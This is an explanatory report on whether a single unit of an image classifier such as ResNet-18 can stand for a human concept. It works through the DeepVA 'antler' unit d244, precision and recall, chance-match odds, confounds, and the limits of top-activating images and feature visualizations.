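# When Can One Unit of an Image-Classification Network Stand for a Human Visual Concept?

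## What is a unit, and what would it mean for one to stand for a concept?

An image-classification network is a computer program that takes in a photograph and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "tiger shark" or "school bus". It learns to do this through training, which adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the scores come out right on a large set of labelled photographs. Between the photograph and the scores, the network computes thousands of intermediate values, and some of these go up when a particular thing is in the picture, such as a wheel or a dog's head. A researcher might name such a value after that thing and treat it as the place where the network keeps the concept. For instance, Bian, Wenskovitch and North (2020), in *DeepVA*, matched "deer with antlers" to one of the 512 numbers that a network called ResNet-18 computes for each image.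 Whether such a name is justified depends on what the number is and what it would have to do to stand for a concept.

### From a photograph to a list of scores

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the family of networks that includes ResNet-18. The 18 is the number of layers with weights on the network's main path. The input is a 224-by-224-pixel crop of a photograph, with three colour values per pixel.

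The first layer consists of 64 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 7 pixels by 7, which the program lays over one patch of the image. It multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. The sum is large when the patch resembles the pattern in the weights (a bright-to-dark edge at a certain slant, perhaps) and small or negative when it doesn't. The program then shifts the filter two pixels along and repeats the sum, until it has a grid of 112 by 112 results. Every negative result becomes zero, a step known as the ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the two operations in one line:

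$$f_{i,j,k} = \max(w_k^T x_{i,j},\ 0)$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ is the patch centred at position $(i,j)$, $w_k$ contains the weights of filter $k$, and $f_{i,j,k}$ is the result. (ResNet-18 also rescales the sums before the ReLU, but this doesn't affect what follows.) The full grid of results for one filter is called a feature map or channel.

Later layers do the same thing to the feature maps of the layer before. Their filters cover only 3 by 3 positions but include all the channels, so a single filter can combine a curve in one place with a texture next to it. Deeper in the network, the maps shrink and the number of channels grows, from 56 by 56 positions with 64 channels to 28 by 28 with 128, 14 by 14 with 256, and finally 7 by 7 with 512. Each position in the last grid draws on a large part of the photograph, so this is the place to look for something as complicated as an antler. ResNets also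 have a distinctive feature called a shortcut, which adds the input of each pair of layers to the pair's output. The ReLU comes after this addition, as He and colleagues specify, so the 512 final maps contain no negative numbers.

The network then applies global average pooling, which Lin and colleagues proposed. It averages the 49 values in each final map, reducing the photograph to a list of 512 numbers. Averaging discards position, which is useful because an antler on the left of the picture should count the same as one on the right. But a map with 9.8 at four positions and zero at the other 45 has the same average as a map with 0.8 everywhere, so a crisp antler in one corner and a faint twiggy texture across the whole picture can produce the same number.

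The last layer computes 1,000 scores, one per category. Each score is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, with its own set of weights. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

### Units, directions and concepts that nobody labelled

In this report, a *unit* is one channel of a convolutional layer or one entry of a layer's output vector. Its *activation* is the single number it produces for a given image or image location. Researchers also use "neuron", "filter" and "feature" to mean roughly the same thing. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a broader definition, in which a unit can be any single number computed from the input.

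A *direction* is a weighted sum of a layer's units, such as 0.6 times unit 12 plus 0.8 times unit 300. A single unit is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. The last layer of ResNet-18 computes weighted sums of its 512 inputs, so it can use a direction as easily as a single unit. Even if those 512 numbers represent "antler", they may do so through a combination of units rather than through one.

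A *concept* is a visual property that people can name and agree on, such as "antler", "striped" or "deer with antlers". Engineers give some concepts, the output classes, a unit of their own. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe this scheme as "one hot", meaning that the correct answer for a tiger shark is a list of 1,000 numbers that are all zero except for a 1 in the tiger shark position. Training raises that unit's output on photographs of tiger sharks, so its response to them is expected. Hartebeest and impala, two horned antelopes, also have output units, but "antler" does not, and the labels used to train ResNet-18 did not mark which photographs contained antlers. A unit that tracks antlers would therefore be a by-product of learning the output classes.

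The original network of Lin and colleagues had one final feature map per category, so each map had an assigned meaning. ResNet-18 instead has 512 final maps for 1,000 categories, with a layer of trained weights in between, and no map is assigned to a category in advance.

Such by-products do occur. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The categories included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", but not "airplane". Yet unit 150 in the last convolutional layer became more active when shown airplanes. On photographs from ImageNet, a separate collection sorted by object, a simple cut-off on the unit's peak activation separated airliners and warplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

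### Local and distributed codes

The practice of asking what a single unit responds to comes from brain research. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from single cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at one orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the search for the images a unit responds to most strongly back to this experiment. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, describes a 1969 lecture in which the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin mocked the idea that cells could be specialised for something as complex as a particular person. He told a story about a surgeon who cuts out a patient's memory of his mother cell by cell and then moves on to "grandmother cells". The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed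 something similar. Decades later, recordings from epilepsy patients revealed a cell that seemed to be a grandmother cell because it responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. But *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the same cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Barwich takes such findings as evidence for sparse coding, in which a small group of cells responds to each thing and a given cell can respond to several things.

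The debate involves two kinds of code. In a local code, one unit represents one concept, and an observer can read it without looking at any other unit. In a distributed code, a concept is a pattern across several units, and each unit takes part in more than one concept. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System*, which argues for the local side, stresses that the activity of one unit in a distributed code has no meaning until one knows what the others are doing.

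In a local code, each unit stands for one concept, so four units that are each either on or off can represent four concepts. If each concept is instead represented by a pair of units, the same four units can represent six concepts, because there are six possible pairs. But each unit then helps represent three concepts. If units 1 and 2 represent "antler" and units 2 and 3 represent "branch", unit 2 alone can't distinguish the two. Pairs can also be ambiguous when two concepts appear together. If "antler" is units 1 and 2 and "fence" is units 3 and 4, a deer behind a fence switches on all four, but so would other combinations of concepts.

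That confusion may be one reason a network develops a local code. Gale and colleagues describe earlier experiments, by their co-author Jeffrey Bowers and others, on networks built to model short-term memory. Networks that had to recall a series of words developed units that were perfectly selective for single letters or words, while networks trained on one word at a time did not. An ordinary image classifier has to give only one answer per photograph, so by this reasoning it is closer to the networks that kept a distributed code, though the analogy is loose because it is a very different kind of network.

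### Precision and recall

Suppose someone suspects that a unit tracks antlers. They collect 1,000 photographs (a *probing set*), 40 of which contain antlers, and record the unit's activation on each. They pick a cut-off and call the unit "strongly active" on every image where its activation is above that cut-off. The unit is strongly active on 50 images, 30 of which contain antlers.

*Precision* is the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. *Recall*, or the hit rate, is the share of images containing the concept that activate the unit strongly, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. The 20 images without antlers that passed the cut-off are false alarms, and the ten images with antlers that fell below it are misses.

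Neither precision nor recall is very informative alone, because a unit can score high on one and low on the other. If we raise the cut-off until only ten images pass, all of them with antlers, precision rises to 100% but recall drops to 25%. A unit that is strongly active on all 1,000 photographs has perfect recall but a precision of 4%.

The choice of word matters as much as the cut-off. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a "pets" unit and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the dogs and the cat. With the label "dog", recall is perfect because both dogs activate the unit, but precision is only two thirds. With "animal", precision is perfect but recall falls to a half. Only "pet" gives perfect precision and recall. Their paper swaps the two terms because it treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so anyone comparing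 figures has to check which convention is in use. The labels "antler", "deer" and "deer with antlers" differ in the same way.

Precision also depends on how common the concept is. The airplane unit's 85.6% is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of airplane images that pass the cut-off and the share of other images that don't. Suppose both shares are 85.6%, and airplanes make up two of every 1,000 images, roughly as they do in ImageNet. Then, for every 1,000 images, fewer than two airplane images pass on average, along with about 144 other images, so precision is a little over 1%. If 72% of airplane images and only 1% of other images passed, balanced accuracy would be about the same, but precision would be around 13%. So a unit can pick out a concept far better than chance even when most of the images that strongly activate it show something else.

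### What "standing for" requires

When people say that a unit "is" the antler unit, they usually run together three claims:

- The unit is active when antlers are present. Recall measures this.
- The unit is active only when antlers are present. Precision measures this.
- The network uses the unit as its concept of an antler, so that what it goes on to do about antlers depends on that unit.

Counting images cannot establish the claim about use. A unit might track antlers closely but hardly affect any score because the last layer gives it weights close to zero. It might also be tracking something that often appears with antlers. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit, we can't tell from the picture whether the bird or the branch was responsible. Bau and colleagues raise the same problem for a unit that activates on trees, asking whether the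 match is a "spurious correlation" or has a causal role. Answering this requires interfering with the network, for example by setting the unit to zero and seeing what gets worse.

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben builds this demand into a definition in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023). He holds that a part of a model represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions. *Coactivation* means that the part becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept. *Functional role* means that removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. The conditions follow from his view that anyone who has a concept can tell roughly what it applies to and can use it, as a child who has learned addition can solve new sums. He allows for degrees of representation and says that perfect representation is the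 exception.

Taken literally, the two conditions are too weak. A unit that was active on every photograph would be active on the ones with antlers, and if the rest of the network relied on it heavily, removing it would ruin the handling of antlers along with everything else. Freiesleben surely doesn't mean to count that as representing "antler", since telling where a concept applies includes telling where it does not. But coactivation needs the explicit requirement that the unit be active only when the concept is present, which is why precision matters as much as recall.

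By this standard, Freiesleben finds the evidence for concepts in single units very weak. He argues that the units researchers put forward often coactivate only loosely with their concepts and do not play the concepts' functional role. He thinks networks probably learn some human concepts, alongside others that people don't use, but he doubts whether each one has its own unit.

He names two groups on the other side. Bau and colleagues removed units from their scene network and concluded that its object detectors were not spurious. However, they also report that several concepts, including "airplane", matched more than one unit, so their network did not have just one unit for each concept. The second group is Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, whom he calls perhaps the strongest proponents of the single-unit view. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they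 came to believe that the typical neuron is understandable.

Their position is more cautious than that label suggests. They say the basic elements of a network are directions, which are often but not always single units, and they describe units that respond to several unrelated things as a major challenge for their programme. They also acknowledge that the field is divided on whether meaningful units exist at all. Their best case rests on more than coactivation. For units that detect curves, they tested drawn curves at many angles, traced the weights leading in and out, and then set weights by hand to build a detector that behaved much like the original. This is strong evidence that the curve units have a functional role, but a curve is a simple shape found early in the network. An antler is much more like the high-level features, such as ears and faces, that they say draw significant scepticism.

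## How was one unit matched to "antler", and how strong is that evidence?

Bian and colleagues came across their antler unit while building DeepVA, a tool for sorting photographs. DeepVA displays images as a scatterplot, with similar pictures close together. An analyst who wants a different grouping drags a few pictures, and the program tries to infer the intended grouping and rearranges the rest. This approach, called semantic interaction, depends on how the program describes the images. A program that records only colours will have trouble grouping pictures by antlers, however many the analyst drags. Bian and colleagues wanted to find out whether descriptions from a trained network would work better.

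They took a ResNet-18 that had already learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories, removed the last layer and kept the 512 numbers that feed into it, one of which is d244. They describe compressing the network's output to 512 dimensions, which could have mixed channels together and made d244 a direction rather than a unit. But d244 is very probably a single unit, because ResNet-18's average pooling already yields 512 numbers. *Explainable interactive projections of images* (Han, Faust and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same research group, also describes its ResNet-18 features as the pooled final maps.

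The photographs came from STL-10, a public collection with ten classes, including deer and birds. Each is 96 by 96 pixels, less than a fifth of the area of ResNet-18's usual input, so an antler may be only a few pixels thick. Bian and colleagues chose STL-10 partly because the common alternatives have even smaller pictures. For the antler task, they used 100 photographs of deer, 50 with antlers and 50 without.

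### From dragged pictures to feature weights

DeepVA measures how different two images are with a weighted distance:

$$D_w(x_i,x_j)=\sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,(x_{i,k}-x_{j,k})^2}$$

Here $x_{i,k}$ is the normalised activation of unit $k$ on image $i$, and the weight $w_k$ sets how much unit $k$ counts. All 512 weights start at 1. Multidimensional scaling then places the images on the screen so that the gaps between them match these distances as closely as two dimensions allow.

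Dragging runs the calculation backwards, so the program looks for weights that would reproduce the analyst's new positions. Suppose there are only two units, one for grass and one for antlers. Deer A has antlers and stands on grass, with activations of 3 for grass and 2 for antlers. Deer B has antlers but stands on snow (0 and 2). Deer C stands on grass and has no antlers (3 and 0). With equal weights, A is 3 away from B but only 2 away from C, so the screen groups the deer by grass. The analyst drags A onto B and puts C at a distance of 2 from both. A weight of 0 for grass and 1 for antlers fits these positions exactly, and the program then uses those weights to rearrange the other pictures.

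A few drags leave the weights of 512 units largely undetermined. In the example that Bian and colleagues describe most fully, the concept is "deer" and the collection is 50 pictures of deer and 50 of birds. They dragged three deer to one corner and three other pictures away from them. Six pictures have only 15 distances between them, far fewer than the 512 weights. A unit that has nothing to do with deer also has a one-in-ten chance of ranking all three deer above or all three below the other three pictures, so about 51 of 512 such units would do so by chance. After the update, the weights of at least three units (d10, d391 and d511) had gone up, but these units were only candidates at that point.

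DeepVA has a slider for each weight, so an analyst can test a candidate by hand. Bian and colleagues tried all three and found that d10 alone could separate the deer. In the antler task, they turned d244 up to its maximum, and the deer spread out in a line according to how much antler they had. In a third task, with 50 pictures of green ground and 50 of blue sky or sea, they matched "ground" to d184.

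The evidence lies in the order of the images along the line, not in the line itself. When one weight is much larger than the others, the distance between two images is just the difference in that one unit's activation, so the images will form a line whichever unit's weight the analyst increases. To examine the order more closely, Bian and colleagues printed the nine deer with the highest values of $d_{244}$ above the nine with the lowest. They concluded that "large values of $d_{244}$ imply the presence of antlers".

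### Comparison with older image features

They also tried the three tasks with two older ways of describing an image, each reduced to 512 numbers. A colour histogram records how much of each colour an image contains. SIFT, short for "scale-invariant feature transform", records small local patterns. Colour histograms were good enough for "ground" but failed on the other two concepts. SIFT mostly worked for "ground" and "deer", though each took more than 30 interactions, and it failed on "antler". The ResNet-18 features worked for all three, and sorting the antlers with them took fewer interactions than either older method needed for the easier tasks.

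This is reasonable evidence that the network's features are better for sorting, although the researchers did the analysis themselves and judged by eye when a layout was good enough and when to give up. But it compares whole sets of 512 features, so it provides little evidence about whether any single feature holds a concept. The deer and birds had already formed separate groups when all the weights were equal, before anyone dragged a picture. Bian and colleagues take this to mean that many features work together to tell deer from birds. So even if d10 can tell them apart alone, it is not the only unit with that information.

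They suggest that the network learned "ground", "deer" and "antlers" because ImageNet's labels cover so many kinds of thing. But *RNNPool* (2020) reports that "deer" is not among the 1,000 categories, and takes its deer pictures from the full ImageNet collection. So a deer unit, like an antler unit, would be a by-product of learning other categories. A unit for horns would help a network recognize the horned antelopes among those categories, and such a unit might respond to antlers too.

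### The odds of two clean rows

A search through 512 units could find one that matches antlers by luck. The probability of this depends on how many of the 18 printed deer fit the pattern. Bian and colleagues show the pictures but give no counts, so the calculation here assumes that all nine deer in the top row have antlers and all nine in the bottom row have none.

If a unit has no connection with antlers, its ranking is a random shuffle of the 100 deer. The first has antlers with probability 50/100, the second (if the first did) with probability 49/99, and so on:

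$$\frac{50}{100}\times\frac{49}{99}\times\cdots\times\frac{42}{92}\approx 0.0013$$

Among 512 unrelated units, we would expect about 0.67 to have a clean top row. If the units are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 49%. So a clean top row alone would be very weak evidence.

The bottom row adds a lot. Once nine antlered deer have gone to the top, 91 deer remain, 50 of them without antlers. The chance that the last nine all come from those 50 is:

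$$\frac{50}{91}\times\frac{49}{90}\times\cdots\times\frac{42}{83}\approx 0.0032$$

Multiplying the two gives about 0.000004, so we would expect about 0.002 such units among 512. The table also covers slightly less clean rows.

| Result for an unrelated unit | Probability | Expected among 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine antlered deer on top | 0.0013 | 0.67 |
| Nine antlered on top, nine antlerless at the bottom | 0.000004 | 0.002 |
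| The same, with at most one exception in each row | 0.0004 | 0.21 |

Multiplying by 512 already accounts for the search, whether the researchers found the unit by dragging pictures or by trying sliders. It doesn't account for units whose values are *low* when antlers are present. Such a unit would have sorted the deer just as well, because the distance formula squares the differences, and counting these units as matches doubles every figure. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses the same kind of reasoning in a formal significance test for networks that process tables of data, with the null hypothesis that no unit responds preferentially to any concept.

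If neither row contains a wrong deer, luck is a poor explanation for d244's match to "antler". But one wrong deer in each row would make a lucky match about a hundred times more likely, and in pictures this small it may sometimes be hard to tell whether a deer has short antlers or is standing in front of a twig.

### Antlers, stags and bare branches

The calculation only rules out a unit whose ranking is unrelated to antlers. A unit that responds to something else that tends to appear with antlers would pass easily, and photographs of deer contain many such things. In nearly all deer species only the males grow antlers, so an antlered deer almost always has a male's heavier neck and build. Males shed and regrow their antlers each year, so the presence of antlers also varies with the season, as do coat colour and background. Pose may differ too, if photographers prefer stags with their heads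 up.

Suppose that 45 of the 50 antlered deer have thick necks, and so do 5 of the 50 without antlers. A unit that tracked thick necks perfectly and ignored antlers would fill its top row with a random selection of thick-necked deer. About 35% of the time, all nine would have antlers. The bottom row would have no antlered deer equally often, so the chance of both happening is about one in eight, roughly 30,000 times the chance for an unrelated unit. The bottom row therefore does little to help distinguish an antler unit from a neck unit.

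Bian and colleagues were aware of this kind of problem. They contrasted deer with birds because pictures of both tend to have trees in the background, and they mention wanting to avoid the trap of "wolf==snow", a reference to a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow around them. They describe no similar matching of the antlered and antlerless deer. They do note that antlers have similar shapes to the trees behind them. When they used SIFT features, birds in trees ended up among the deer, which they attribute to this similarity. ResNet-18's features are much richer, but a unit that responds to thin forking shapes would still rank both a stag and a doe in front of a bare bush highly.

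A collection of deer pictures also can't show which of several related concepts the unit tracks. Bian and colleagues use "antler" and "deer with antlers" interchangeably. In their 100 pictures, both labels apply to exactly the same images, and so would "horned animal". Pictures of an impala, a leafless tree, a pair of antlers on a wall, and a stag with its antlers edited out would help to separate these possibilities. The matches for d10 and d184 have the same weakness. A unit that separates deer from birds might respond to fur or four legs, and one that separates green ground from blue sky might respond to green.

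### What the study left untested

The study includes no images without deer, and it doesn't measure recall. The two rows show only 18 of the 100 deer, taken from the two ends of the ranking. If a unit got those 18 right and ranked the other 82 at random, a cut-off at the halfway point would catch an average of 29.5 of the 50 antlered deer. That is a recall of 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. The scatterplot of the deer suggests that d244 does better than that, but Bian and colleagues don't report how many deer ended up on the wrong side.

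They also didn't test d244 on a held-out set, meaning pictures that played no part in choosing the unit. Even if the match isn't a fluke, the best of 512 candidates on one set of pictures will usually do a little worse on the next. More pictures of deer were available. git-disl's *stl10 datset*, a summary page for the collection, lists 500 training and 800 test images per class, or 1,300 of deer. Someone would have had to mark which of the extra deer had antlers, but a few hundred pictures would have been enough for a decent estimate of precision and recall.

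Other researchers have since run similar checks on their own units. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) named 64 units and tested the names on new pictures from Google Images. It counted a name as confirmed if the unit was active on at least 80% of the pictures of the concept, and 32 units passed. One of them, labelled "snowy mountain", was active on 95% of the snowy mountain pictures but also on 53% of the others. If d244 were also active on that many pictures without antlers, it would be a poor antler detector, and a test using only antler pictures would not reveal this. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses an image generator to make new pictures from a unit's label, then measures how well the unit's activation separates them from random images.

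The study does not show whether ResNet-18 uses d244 as a concept of antlers. Bian and colleagues ran no ablations, and they had removed the layer that produces the category scores, so their system made no classifications that d244 could affect.

DeepVA's main aim was to test whether network features help people sort images, and it presents the interpretation of individual features as a "side benefit". Bian and North (2021), in *DeepSI*, cite it as a 2019 paper from a workshop on machine learning from user interactions. For sorting deer, a unit that tracks thick necks would be nearly as useful as one that tracks antlers, because the analyst can see the result and correct it. Bian and colleagues sometimes say that large values of d244 "imply" antlers, and elsewhere say only that d244 is "related to" the concept. Their evidence supports the weaker statement much better.

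### From reweighting units to retraining the network

Later work from the same group dropped the weighting step that had led to d244. DeepSI applies semantic interaction to text, using BERT, a language model that describes each document with 768 numbers. Bian and North compared it with a baseline that followed the DeepVA design of fixed features and adjustable weights. In DeepSI, the analyst's drags retrain BERT itself, and there are no separate weights.

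The retrained model and the fixed-feature version were compared on 62 research articles about COVID-19, covering four risk factors. After an analyst had dragged three articles from each group, the retrained model formed four clean clusters. The fixed-feature version still mixed the groups together, even after further drags, although it could separate two groups when the task had only two. In simulated tests on three larger text collections, the retrained model reached about 90% accuracy or more. The fixed-feature version improved slightly on the task with two groups and not noticeably on the tasks with three or four. Separating antlers from no antlers is a two-group task, the kind that suits fixed features best. *NeuralSI* (2024) combined the text model and the scatterplot projection in one trainable network, which ran faster with slightly lower accuracy.

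For images, Han and colleagues kept the fixed ResNet-18 features but added saliency maps, a check that DeepVA lacked. These maps highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to the heavily weighted features. When they dragged pictures of horses with people away from pictures of horses alone, the highlighting shifted towards the people. When they sorted soybean pods by the number of seeds, two three-seed pods landed near the two-seed ones. For at least one of these pods, the highlighting was mostly on a spot of disease, which is a likely reason for the error. With all the weight on d244, the maps could show whether the highlighted region was the antlers, the neck or a bush.

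Han and colleagues also used their system to separate animals with open mouths from animals with closed ones. In a small collection, with five or six pictures of each of five animals, all the open-mouthed animals ended up together, including two sharks that nobody had dragged. Lin, Faust and North (2024), in *ImageSI*, later tried the same reweighting method on 40 pictures of sharks and snakes, and it did much worse. On a score where 0 means that the groups overlap and 1 is ideal, they had trouble getting above 0.3 by reweighting, while retraining ResNet-18 from the drags raised the score to about 0.65. The two collections were different, so this isn't a strict failure to replicate, but it shows how a result that looks convincing in a handful of pictures can weaken when it is measured on more of them. The evidence for d244 also comes from a handful of pictures and hasn't been measured on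 more.

Retraining is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret units, because ImageSI changes the network's own weights and unit 244 may no longer respond to what it did before. If a unit tracked open mouths afterwards, the analyst would have trained it to do so, whereas unit 244 was interesting because nobody had trained it to find antlers. Lin, Faust and North also warn that unrelated or contradictory drags may confuse the retrained model. Reweighting avoids this because it doesn't change the network.

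The most recent system in this line is CriterionSI, which Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) present in *Drag, Infer, Reproject*. It uses a language model to suggest in words, from each drag, what the analyst might be sorting by. When several drags support the same suggestion, the program applies it to the whole collection. They tested it on 72 photographs of people, using features from a newer network than ResNet-18 and a simulated analyst that sorted by mood. Reweighting alone barely exceeded 0.1 on a similar score, while CriterionSI reached 0.44.

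CriterionSI sometimes selects a different concept from the one the simulated analyst is using. When the target was "action", for instance, it might choose "body posture", because the two divide the photographs in much the same way. Liu and colleagues saw no clear loss of performance when this happened, and they point out that a neighbouring concept can even be informative. That view is sensible for sorting, but it also means that we can't tell from a good arrangement of the pictures which concept produced it, and the name "antler" for d244 rests on such an arrangement.

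## What do the highest- and lowest-ranked images show, and what do they miss?

The two rows of deer behind the name "antler" are a small example of a standard method for finding out what a unit responds to. Researchers rank a large collection of images by the unit's activation and look at both ends of the ranking. They don't need labels, because they decide what the images have in common after seeing them. But any nine images have several things in common, and the images at the two ends can leave out most of what the unit does.

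### How the ranking works

1. Choose a probing set, such as the 50,000 photographs that ImageNet reserves for testing.
2. Run every image through the network and record the unit's feature map.
3. Reduce each map to one number, usually its maximum or its mean.
4. Sort the images by that number.
5. Crop the images at each end to the region where the unit is most active.
6. Name what the crops share.

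The probing set limits the possible answers. A ranking of 100 deer can't reveal that the unit responds even more strongly to bare trees.

The choice between maximum and mean can also change how images rank. The two maps from the pooling example, one with 9.8 at four positions and the other with 0.8 everywhere, tie on the mean, but the first ranks far higher on the maximum. The maximum favours small, crisp objects, while the mean gives more weight to textures that fill the picture. One good reason to use the mean for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 is that the final layer receives that number. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a mix of 30% maximum and 70% mean to generate images for a feature, because the maximum alone tended to produce repetitive textures.

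Cropping shows where the unit was active, but only roughly. Each position in ResNet-18's final 7-by-7 grid lines up with a 32-by-32-pixel square of the photograph, though its value can depend on a much larger area. If the crops for d244 all showed the tops of heads, that would be evidence against the unit responding to thick necks. It could still be responding to thin forking shapes, because an antler and the twigs behind it can fall in the same crop.

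### Images made to maximise a unit

Instead of searching for photographs, a researcher can make an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. The program starts from random noise, works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. It then repeats this many times. Left alone, the process tends to produce something that looks like noise, so researchers add a penalty for unnatural-looking images. Zhou and colleagues write the goal as:

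$$x^{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_x\ \big(s(x) - \lambda R(x)\big)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the unit's activation on image $x$, $R(x)$ is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The resulting images are called feature visualizations.

Synthesised images might separate things that occur together in photographs. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so the top photographs can't show which of the two a unit responds to, but a synthesised image could contain only eyes. Similarly, an image synthesised for d244 might show antlers without a stag. But the penalty also shapes the image. If it favours smooth images, the result will be smooth whether or not smoothness affects the unit's activation.

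### Can people predict a unit from its extremes?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much people learn from both kinds of image. They used Inception V1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel, nine that activated it very little, and two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's ranking. They had to pick the new photograph that activated the channel strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

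Participants were right 92% of the time with photographs as the reference images and 82% of the time with synthesised images, and their correct answers took about 3.7 seconds longer with the synthesised ones. Without reference images, they were close to chance. This experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 found the same advantage for photographs. In that experiment, accuracy was 73% with a single top photograph and 64% with a single synthesised image. With nine images from each end of the activation range, it rose to 91% for photographs and 72% for synthesised images. People with experience of image-classification networks did no better than people without it, and channels that looked especially interpretable weren't significantly easier than random ones.

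Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that these are best-case figures, because the test photographs came from the extremes of the ranking. Participants also didn't have to identify the concept. A participant who had seen nine stags would correctly choose a stag over a doe whether the unit tracked antlers or necks. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and couldn't tell how they had done it.

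A 2021 follow-up by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, addressed the causes of activation more directly. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit, made two copies of each, and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each copy with a flat colour. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation as high as possible in the other. Participants saw nine reference images and chose the copy they thought activated the unit more.

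| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthesised | 67% |
| Photographs | 67% |
| Both kinds together | 67% |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% |
| None | 60% |

Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. Synthesised images didn't beat photographs, as they should have if they isolated the cause of a unit's activation. Blurred photographs, the closest thing in this experiment to cropping, pointed participants to the region that mattered most, but they didn't beat unblurred photographs either. A simple rule that ignores the references, choosing the copy whose main object is still visible, scored 63%.

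The square had a fixed size and shape, so it may often have covered only part of what mattered, or other things too. Even so, people seem to learn much more from the highest- and lowest-ranked images about which photographs will activate a unit than about which part of a photograph activates it. To choose between "antler" and "thick neck" for d244, we need to know which part activates it.

Larger networks have not proved easier to interpret, even though having more units might reduce the need for one unit to represent several things. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the original two-photograph task on 767 units from nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. With photographs as references,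 accuracy was around 80% for all of them. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, by then almost ten years old, and the newest designs did slightly worse. So there is little reason to expect that repeating the antler search in a bigger network would, by itself, turn up a cleaner unit.

### Why synthesised images can mislead

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives a possible reason why synthesised images help less than people had hoped. It shows that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualizations show anything, even the Mona Lisa, while it processes photographs almost exactly as before. The paper also reports a problem in an ordinary, unaltered network.

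One study synthesised images for the output units of Inception V1, whose intended meanings are known, and compared the activations these images caused in every earlier layer with those caused by photographs. A similarity score of 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same category, and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different categories. The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, a synthesised cat had about as much in common with a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would. The similarity rose only in the last third.

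Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, because a synthesised cat can have odd colours and edges and still show what makes the cat unit respond. The difference in the middle layers, where units respond to things like parts of objects, is more serious. If the synthesised image activates the cat unit through different processing, it is poor evidence of how photographs activate it. The test covered output units and not hidden ones like d244, but there is no obvious reason to trust synthesised images more for hidden units. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to explore ideas, not to confirm them, and always looking at real images as well.

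### The missing middle

Even perfectly reliable extremes would leave a gap. Suppose we know the image that activates a unit most, the image that activates it least, and both activations. We want to predict the activation $f(x)$ on some other image. A lazy strategy is to guess the halfway point every time, which can never be wrong by more than half the range:

$$\left|\,f(x)-\frac{f_{\max}+f_{\min}}{2}\,\right| \le \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

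Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method that uses only the two extremes can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, another unit could have the same extremes but very different values in between. Knowing the extremes doesn't even guarantee that we can tell whether a new image's value is closer to the top or the bottom.

This is a worst-case result. The top images of trained units are clearly more informative than that, or people couldn't have scored 92%. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested how far down the ranking the top images remain a good guide, using two versions of ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18. They kept the same reference images but replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation.

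Accuracy dropped sharply at the first step, and almost to chance with synthesised references, even though an image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of images do. Accuracy with photographs kept falling at the later steps, and units that had been easy to interpret from the most extreme images did not reliably stay so. Some drop is expected, since an image that activates the unit less may show the same pattern less clearly. Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether the top images formed a separate cluster of activations, which would have made the harder test unfair. They found no separate cluster, only a single peak that tapered off smoothly.

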